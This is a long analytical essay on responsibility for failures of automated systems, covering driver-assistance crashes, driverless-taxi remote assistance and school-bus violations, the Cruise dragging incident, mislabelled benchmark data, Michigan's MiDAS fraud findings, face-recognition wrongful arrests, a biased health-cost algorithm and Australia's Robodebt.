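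The agency also found 111 cases in which a car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. These are closer to mode errors than to inattention, because a driver may turn the wheel slightly without realising that this has switched off the automatic steering. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions. A camera that only checked the driver's eyes might not have prevented either kind of crash.

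Tesla recalled about two million US cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on drivers' attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked. It was concerned that updated cars had still crashed, and that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. Even a useful update would not prevent every crash, so crashes after the recall do not prove that the remedy failed. To measure its effect, the agency would have to compare crashes per mile driven with Autopilot engaged, on similar roads, before and after the update.

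Full Self-Driving, which works on more kinds of road than Autopilot, also requires the driver's constant supervision. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the system's performance in glare, fog and dust after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later, the agency opened another into reports that cars using the system had broken traffic laws, such as by running red lights. Better driver monitoring would not correct faults like these, although an attentive driver might catch some of them.

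In the Benavides case, a Miami jury considered how to divide responsibility for a crash. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, but he said he had believed the car would warn him and brake if something was in front of it.

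In August 2025, the jury held the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. These percentages are the jury's judgement of fault, not a measurement of how much each party contributed to the crash. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla, which had argued that the driver alone caused the crash, appealed.

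The NTSB also found that the driver had overridden the system in a 2026 crash in Texas. An override strengthens a manufacturer's defence because the car was following the driver's command. But it does not settle whether the manufacturer is responsible if the driver misunderstood what the car would still do. To find out whether that happened, investigators need to know what the car displayed and what the driver believed, as well as which pedal the driver pressed.

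### Who is responsible when the driver stops watching

Manufacturers point first to the driver's role. Ford tells drivers in its manual that they are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times. The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in the San Antonio crash. Drivers also drink, speed and use phones in cars without automation. Between 2020 and 2023, about 30 to 32 per cent of US traffic deaths occurred in crashes involving alcohol.

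The Philadelphia crash might have happened without automation. An intoxicated driver going more than 70 mph in a work zone could easily have hit the Elantra while steering by hand. The driver just ahead of the Ford avoided the Elantra but lost control and hit the barriers. The investigation cannot show what the Ford's driver would have done without BlueCruise, and she might have driven even less safely.

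The NTSB argues that designers should plan for people's predictable tendency to stop watching. In 2020, it asked NHTSA and SAE to develop standards for driver monitoring that would "account for foreseeable misuse of the automation". This does not excuse the driver, but it means that a manufacturer cannot deal with the problem by forbidding misuse in the manual.

An IIHS survey that the NTSB cites is evidence that misuse of partial automation does not depend only on drivers' character. The share of owners who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent, depending on the manufacturer. Some of this gap may be due to different brands attracting different buyers, but design and marketing are plausible causes too.

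The NTSB has the better argument about the San Antonio crash, because Ford's system was supposed to detect distraction, yet it rated a driver who was mostly looking at a screen as attentive. The driver was still at fault for looking away, but that does not make Ford's choice of a 0.2-second reset reasonable.

Its argument is weaker when misuse takes more effort or the remedy would create new dangers. A car that braked for every uncertain radar signal could cause crashes, and no camera will detect every attempt to fool it. A longer reset time carries much less risk than lower braking thresholds. It would mainly make the system less convenient, and researchers have not shown that partial automation prevents crashes that emergency braking would not.

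### New rules for monitoring and braking

In April 2026 letters, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require monitoring systems that count repeated short glances and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. The NTSB asked Ford to make similar changes, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to reduce how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. The requests to Ford cover only new vehicles.

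The NTSB also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on the design of partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle. BlueCruise allowed speeds of up to 80 mph with the driver's hands off the wheel and up to 113 mph with hands on it. The board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said in a statement that hands-free driving technology needs oversight (NTSB, 2026).

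Since 2024, the EU has required new car models to have systems that warn distracted drivers, and it extended this requirement to all new cars from July 2026. The rule applies to manual driving as well as partial automation. The United States had no equivalent requirement as of March 2026. NHTSA was researching how to test such systems, and it told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest in helping to develop a standard.

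NHTSA has adopted a braking rule that most new cars and other light vehicles must meet from September 2029. They will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the rule does not specify how much they must slow the vehicle.

The rule would have required the Philadelphia car to stop completely if it had been travelling at the 45 mph limit, but only to brake somewhat at the speed the driver had chosen. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph might hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the same distance as a car that could just stop from 62 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, this reduction in speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent. A car that braked later could hit the obstacle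 at well over 39 mph and still comply with the rule.

IIHS raised the top speed in its braking test to 43 mph in 2025. Euro NCAP now tests how cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle when the car approaches at up to about 81 mph, a range that includes the speeds of both Ford crashes.

None of these braking tests covers drunk driving. Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to issue a final rule by November 2024 requiring new cars to have technology that detects or prevents impaired driving, but the department missed the deadline. In March 2026, the NTSB reported that NHTSA expected to finish analysing public comments in November 2026 and had given no date for a final rule.

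## Incidents with driverless taxis and their remote staff

Driverless taxis still depend on people, some of whom work thousands of miles away. Most of the public evidence about their work comes from Waymo, which had about 3,000 cars in February 2026. In 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, caused a severe injury when its software moved the car dangerously without an order from a remote worker.

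### Advice and remote driving

In *remote assistance*, staff elsewhere respond to a driverless vehicle's requests for help without steering it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The car sends an agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent looks at live video and a 3D picture of what the car's sensors have detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and replies. In harder cases the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The software drives throughout, and it can reject the advice or find a solution before the agent replies.

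In *remote driving*, a person elsewhere operates the vehicle, so connection delays matter more than in remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a delay limit for remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 30 mph, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds.

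Companies differ in what they let remote staff do. Tesla told Markey that its staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph, while Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, said its design does not allow this. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

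Remote advice can come close to control. A car that follows a path drawn by a remote assistant goes where the assistant chose, even though software turns the wheel. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the test should be whether the car and the assistant together are safe enough. This is a better test than whether the assistant's role is called advice or control, because wrong advice can also cause a crash.

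All the companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The assurance is plausible if a remote agent proposes a path through a parked lorry, because the software can compare the path with what its sensors detect. It is much less convincing when the car has requested a fact that its software could not establish.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars need help. May Mobility replied that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. That may be true, but without the figures outsiders cannot work out how much a fleet's safety depends on its remote staff.

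### The school buses in Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta, Georgia, stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals, because children may be crossing. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

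Waymo explained the fault in a recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

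The rule about clearing the way had caused no known trouble of this kind before the prediction method changed. Earlier tests of the rule could not have revealed a fault that depended on a later release, which is why a software change needs new evidence.

Waymo's engineers found the problem in October and updated the cars' software between 5 and 17 November. Waymo formally recalled 3,067 cars on 10 December, when all of them already had the update. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

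The fault probably does not explain every violation. It affected cars that were stopping or had already stopped, but the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that some cars had not stopped at all. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards. That count starts three months before the faulty release.

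### Violations after the fix

On 5 November, Waymo told the Austin district that software updates were in place. By 20 November, the district had recorded five more violations. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the update, because the rollout took until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused.

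In early December, the district offered its buses and a car park for a day of data collection. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for about four hours (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In a statement to FOX 7 Austin, Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

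Two or three more violations followed the exercise, according to Hafezizadeh, and by mid-January the district's count had reached 24. The exercise may still have been useful, because engineers need time to turn recordings into tested software. But two cars in a car park for four hours could sample only a few of the situations that arise on a busy road.

### A wrong answer on 12 January

One of the January violations had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause.

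At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It was daylight and clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then drove past the bus.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, but nobody was hurt.

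In the Tempe crash, the software misjudged a hazard and Uber relied on a person to notice. In Austin, the software stopped the car and requested help, and the remote agent made the mistake. The agent did not have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, but an agent who answers a request sees the scene for the first time, without the preparation that Bainbridge's plant operators gave themselves.

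The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered "No". Markey's office raised two possibilities, a slow connection and an agent without a US driving licence. A slow connection seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the bus was stationary and its stop arms were still out after the reply, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter. The lack of a licence is also doubtful, since Waymo exempts only agents abroad from holding a US licence, and this one was in Michigan. The agent could also have misread the picture or answered too quickly.

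If the preliminary account is right, at least two causes of the violation pass the but-for test. The car would have stayed where it was if the agent had answered correctly, or if the software had either recognised the bus's signals without help or refused to move while a stop arm was visible. The November fix could have worked perfectly in this car and still not have prevented the violation, because it changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against staying put and did not make the agents' answers more accurate.

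Even very accurate agents will make such mistakes if they answer enough questions. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose they meet 5,000 and request help with 5 per cent of them, and the agents answer correctly 99 per cent of the time. The agents would still give two or three wrong answers a week, though not all of them would lead to a violation.

Waymo could have a second agent check any answer that would let a car pass a possible school bus. As with paired sensors, this would help less if both agents made the same mistake, which they might because they would see the same video. It would also take staff time.

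### Whether the recall worked

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Austin alone had counted 19 by late November 2025 and only five more by mid-January, so NHTSA must be including later incidents, incidents in other cities or a different selection of cases.

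Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. Austin recorded five violations in the eight weeks to mid-January. At that rate, it would have recorded about 12 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. The lack of citations is therefore unlikely to be luck and is substantial evidence of progress. However, Waymo may have driven less near schools, and violations that cameras don't record don't lead to citations.

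Waymo's reply also does not resolve NHTSA's question. If violations continued until March and then stopped, a later change may have solved the problem, which would mean the December 2025 recall was inadequate when Waymo filed it.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that the November updates had made its cars better than people at handling school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). That is a low standard, because human drivers often pass school buses illegally. Hafezizadeh said that cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger cars.

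Testing the comparison requires knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus, which Waymo could publish for its own cars. Waymo reached 24 violations in roughly half a school year, during which Austin's cameras would have recorded about 3,500 in total, so its share was about 0.7 per cent. Its cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.7 per cent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

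The fault would be unacceptable even if the cars had a better-than-average record. Hafezizadeh credits the cameras with reducing repeat offences, as drivers who are fined tend to learn from it. Waymo can correct all its cars at once when it finds the right fix, but until then any of them can repeat the error.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. It had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

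*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at a later hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. Video at the hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Firefighters stuck behind a stalled car could therefore have had trouble reaching Waymo to get it moved.

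Requests for help can quickly exceed what remote staff can handle, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every two hours, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The cars send 500 requests an hour, which take 15,000 seconds of work, so about four agents are busy at any time and a staff of 20 is more than enough in normal conditions. If the traffic lights fail and each car needs help ten times an hour, the cars send 10,000 requests an hour, enough to keep about 83 agents busy.

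The 20 agents can answer only 2,400 requests an hour, or one from each of the 1,000 cars every 25 minutes. If each car drives for five and a half minutes between requests and stands still while it waits, it will spend about 19 of those 25 minutes waiting for an agent. At any moment, about 760 cars will be standing in the road, even though the software in each car is working as designed and each agent is answering promptly.

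Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for its 3,000 cars. With the invented figures, about 12 or 13 of them would be busy on an ordinary day, and all 70 could keep up until the average car needed help about 2.8 times an hour. The true request rate is secret, so this calculation does not show whether 70 agents are enough. An average day is a poor basis for deciding how many agents to have on duty, because a power cut can affect every car in a city at once.

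Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The software did contribute, however, because it generated the requests. Waymo admitted that it had set its confirmation rules during early deployment and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. The procedure had worked in smaller power cuts but failed when many more cars depended on it, so Waymo's earlier experience had not adequately validated it for an outage on this scale.

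Soon after the event, the legal scholar Smith suggested other possible contributors in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and labelled them as speculation. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless connections, the cars might have rejected the agents' advice, or Waymo might have handled the queue badly. Smith also noticed that some cars were blocking others. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, a car may get permission to move while the car in front of it is still waiting, so clearing such a jam requires someone to treat the cars as a group.

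Smith also questions whether a car that waits in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should be called Level 4. A Level 4 system should be able to reach a safe stop without help. If the car cannot, Smith argues, Level 3 may be more accurate, although nobody in a driverless taxi is expected to take over.

At the March hearing, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that the company can add agents as demand grows and that their location made no difference in the outage (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). He may well be right about location, but the extra agents clearly did not arrive fast enough. Requests can multiply within minutes of a power cut, so additional staff have to be trained and available beforehand.

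Waymo's main remedy was to start sending its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations from remote agents. This removes some checks that might catch an error, but in a power cut those checks may not be worth the delays they cause. If the software alone made an unsafe choice at one dark junction in 10,000, and agents caught nine out of ten of those errors, they would prevent fewer than one unsafe choice on average over 7,000 junctions. Hundreds of stalled cars in front of fire engines could easily do more harm than that.

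Driverless taxis also cause trouble in emergencies other than power cuts. In July 2026, NHTSA's head wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders, according to CarPro's *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (2026). School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes how an officer in Austin had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) concludes that companies must either improve the technology or employ more remote staff who can quickly move cars out of the way.

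In November 2026, Waymo announced a recall to improve how its cars respond to police and others who direct traffic by hand. Officers also had to direct traffic this way during the San Francisco outage. Waymo had finished the update on 6 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo was still working on the fix for a second recall, over cars that entered closed motorway lanes. It had stopped using US motorways after California barred its cars from them.

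### The Cruise dragging

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise explained in its recall notice that the car moved the second time because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, which is sensible after a minor scrape. With a person under the car, the only safe response was to stay still. The software made both the wrong classification and the decision to move, and no agent had given it bad advice.

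In the same notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that drove five million miles would have had a 5 to 39 per cent chance of encountering one, so road testing on that scale would probably have missed the fault. Engineers could have found it sooner by staging collisions with a dummy and checking what the car did next, but only if they had thought to test for a person trapped underneath.

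Cruise's account to regulators made the consequences worse for the company. Its staff met officials the day after the crash and planned to show them a video of it rather than describe it. Lawyers whom Cruise later hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video in some of the meetings, and that the staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only the part of the video up to the car's first stop.

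The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped its driverless service in other states and recalled all 950 of its cars, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000 for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. The false report shows a problem with relying on companies to describe their own incidents. Regulators who had read only Cruise's first reports would have recorded a collision in which the taxi braked and stopped.

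Software and staff divided the work differently in a less serious collision in January 2026. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a child who had run into the road, causing minor injuries. According to preliminary NTSB findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the child got up and walked to the kerb, and the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote worker in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

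The two collisions differed too much to prove that Waymo's arrangement would have prevented the dragging. But requiring a remote agent's approval before a car moves after hitting someone would be a reasonable precaution. Such collisions are rare, so the extra requests would add little to the agents' workload, and the car can usually stay still while it waits. The agent would need a view of the road beside and beneath the car, since an agent who could not see the woman might have approved the movement that dragged her.

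## Audits and public inquiries into faulty data

Data auditors begin by checking thousands of records rather than by investigating an accident, and most of those records have never harmed anyone. Courts and public inquiries have also examined schemes in which one fault in the data harmed thousands of people in the same way.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Developers score image software by comparing its answers with labels that people have attached to test pictures. If a label is wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). Software flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and paid online workers checked these examples and confirmed that about half were mislabelled.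 On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in a test set were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for quick sketches.

The best known of the ten, ImageNet, has 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 categories. The workers confirmed errors in 6 per cent of them. Experts then examined a sample of the photographs that the software had not flagged and found problems in 16 per cent, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20 per cent. But more than half of the problems in that sample were photographs that showed two categories, so the original label was incomplete rather than wrong. Without such cases, the estimate falls to about 9 per cent.

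In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to relabel every photograph and found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. Most people would have missed some of these errors. For example, a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake. The team established this by tracing the picture to a biologist in Utah.

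Correcting the labels in ImageNet hardly changed the overall ranking of models. But when Northcutt and colleagues scored the models only on the mislabelled photographs, using the corrected labels, the top model fell to 29th of 34. They suspected that large models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. The comparison was probably unfair, however, because it included only photographs for which workers had agreed with a label proposed with the help of ResNet-50. ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18 took the top two places.

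Rankings are less stable in some other fields. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found that correcting errors in a test of database queries substantially changed how the competing programs ranked.

Even where rankings hold, the scores can mislead. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5 per cent of the labels in a collection of scanned documents were wrong. If the test pages have the same error rate, a model that classified every page correctly would score 89.5 per cent. A model that scores 98.8 per cent would have to repeat at least 9.3 of every 10.5 wrong labels. About 35 per cent of the test pages also had a near-copy in the training data. This data leakage may explain how models learned the wrong labels.

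Developers who want a harder test often keep only the pictures that current models get wrong, which can raise the share of wrong labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tried this on ImageNet with 66 models. Among the 1,892 photographs that every model got wrong, 61 per cent of those with a clear verdict were mislabelled, compared with 11.1 per cent of the whole set. On those figures, a mislabelled photograph was about 12 times as likely to be in the "hard" test as a correctly labelled one.

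Errors in driving data are more obviously connected to safety. KITTI is a set of street scenes that researchers use to train and test detection software. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people mark every visible object and found 60 per cent more than the original labellers had marked. Many of the additions were small, partly hidden or in areas that the original labellers had deliberately ignored. A stricter count included only larger objects that annotators were confident about, and the missing objects then equalled 2.4 per cent of the original total.

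*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found 228 unlabelled pedestrians in 1,497 of the KITTI images, in which the original labellers had marked 896. Software trained on such images may learn to treat an unlabelled pedestrian as background, and tests that use them count detecting one as an error. But KITTI is a research collection, and none of these audits traced a wrong label to an injury.

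### Michigan's false findings of fraud

A wrong record does more damage when an agency acts on it automatically. From late 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. It compared claims with other records, such as wages reported by employers, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. The Associated Press (2017) described a lawsuit alleging that the software sent questions and then made the decision itself.

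Claimants' lawyers said that the software also spread a worker's pay for a three-month period evenly over its weeks. A person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would then seem to have hidden earnings from March. Even if the employer's record was accurate, the software's weekly figures would be wrong, as a payslip would have shown.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015, and that when the state reviewed some of them, 93 per cent of the findings were wrong. The review covered more than 20,000 claims, according to Bridge Michigan. These cases were decided by computer, so the rate may not apply to the rest. Even if all the unreviewed findings were correct, at least a third of the total was wrong.

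Jason Doss, who lived near Detroit, had lost more than $14,000 from his pay by February 2017. The agency said he still owed nearly $70,000, including a penalty of more than $62,000. He was one of many workers who said nobody had told them exactly what they had done wrong.

In autumn 2015, the agency said that staff would start double-checking the system's findings. In April 2016, a state audit found that the agency still needed to explain its accusations better (FOX 17, 2016). The state settled a federal lawsuit in 2017 by agreeing to reforms. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the people in a separate class action were entitled to compensation, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Not everyone wrongly accused could claim a share, because eligibility depended partly on when the state had first taken their money (Michigan Public, 2022).

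### Unequal errors in face recognition

Face recognition software trained on correctly labelled photographs can still make more errors for some groups, for instance because its developers had few pictures of them. An early audit, *Gender Shades* by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so these figures do not show how often police searches return the wrong person.

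NIST, the US standards agency, tests algorithms that identify people from their faces. It reported in 2019 that the accuracy of most algorithms it tested varied between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives one algorithm's false match rates as 0.1 per cent for Black women, 0.025 per cent for Black men and 0.01 per cent for white men. The association, which represents the industry, stresses that all these rates are low.

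These false match rates are low for unlocking a phone, which compares a face with one stored owner, but a police search compares one picture with a whole database. At those rates, a search of a million photographs would produce about 100 false matches if everyone involved was a white man, and about 1,000 if everyone was a Black woman. Police can require a closer resemblance, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

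The gaps alone do not prove that unrepresentative training data caused them, because lighting and cameras also affect some groups more than others. But the 2019 tests suggest that training data contributed. Many algorithms had high false match rates for East Asian faces, while some developed in China did not. Developers there probably had more East Asian faces to train on.

NIST's running record, *FRTE Demographics*, still compares error rates by age, sex and race in a table last updated in March 2025. In slides, NIST's Grother shows large gains in accuracy for one company's algorithms between 2017 and 2026 and warns of the risk of using old versions. A police force that bought its software years ago may therefore get worse results than current tests suggest. Better average accuracy does not show that the gap between groups has closed.

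Unequal error rates in face recognition have affected shoppers as well as suspects. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used the technology to spot suspected shoplifters, and false matches led staff to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that regulators banned the chain from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The regulators noted more false matches in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities.

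### From a poor photograph to an arrest

A lawsuit filed in June 2026 alleges that a poor photograph led to the arrest of Robert Dillon, a Florida man. In November 2023, someone tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Police arrested Dillon for it in August 2024 at his home, about 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) sets out the main allegations, which the police may dispute.

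The first problem was the picture of the suspect, which an officer took by photographing the security footage on a screen with his phone instead of copying it. The suspect's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

An investigator searched a database with these photographs, and according to a police report the software identified Dillon as a match with 93 per cent confidence. But such searches return the closest faces in the database even if the culprit is not in it, as Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error* explains. The score therefore measures resemblance, not the probability that Dillon was guilty. Suppose police run 100 searches, the culprit is in the database in 60 of them, and the software ranks the culprit first in 55. If police arrest the top-ranked person every time, they will arrest 45 innocent people.

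The investigators had good reasons to doubt the match. Licence plate readers had not detected Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident. The restaurant's manager recognised the man as a regular customer. The man had also collected an order placed in advance, so McDonald's probably had his payment details, but the lawsuit alleges that police never requested them.

A witness picked Dillon out of a photo line-up, but the software had chosen him because he resembled the suspect, so he probably looked more like the suspect than the others did. The witness's choice may therefore have seemed more independent of the software's match than it was.

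If the allegations are true, a proper copy of the footage might have prevented the false match, and checking the order records would probably have prevented the arrest. Without the search, police would have had no reason to suspect Dillon. Even software that was equally accurate for everyone could return an innocent person who resembled a blurred picture, so his case does not depend on unequal error rates.

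In July 2025, armed agents arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee over bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away, and she spent six months in jail. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her claim that a detective in Fargo did not corroborate the facial recognition match, although state policy prohibited officers from relying on a match alone.

A Kentucky police department had a similar rule when one of its detectives had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested in 2024. In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The ruling gives detectives a stronger reason to check face recognition matches, since they may have to pay damages themselves.

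Police argue that they use the software as one source among many. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville called it "just one tool in a large toolbox" in response to another wrongful arrest, Common Dreams reports. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, while CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen. Neither count can be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches led to correct arrests, and some innocent people may never learn that the software identified them as a match.

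### Medical cost in place of illness

US health systems use software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used program that predicted how much each patient would cost. The health system used predicted cost as a proxy for illness, but it spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program could therefore predict cost accurately and still underestimate how much care Black patients needed.

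At the cut-off score for automatically qualifying for extra help, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who would receive the help, and *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would have raised this share to 46.5 per cent. The researchers calculated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until both groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

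They also tested different labels on the same patient records. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when a model was trained to predict total cost, and 26.7 per cent when a model was trained to predict the number of active chronic illnesses. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined cost and health, the measured bias fell by 84 per cent.

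This is strong evidence that the choice of label caused much of the disparity, because the researchers changed the label and kept the data the same. The true gap may have been larger, because the researchers counted diagnosed illnesses, and people who see doctors less often have fewer diagnoses on record. The study did not measure whether anyone's health got worse because they missed out on extra help.

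### Robodebt's invented debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, estimated people's fortnightly income by taking their annual income from tax records and dividing it evenly between fortnights. The tax records were accurate, but welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and then loses her job. She claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the second half. In this simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of pay above $100.

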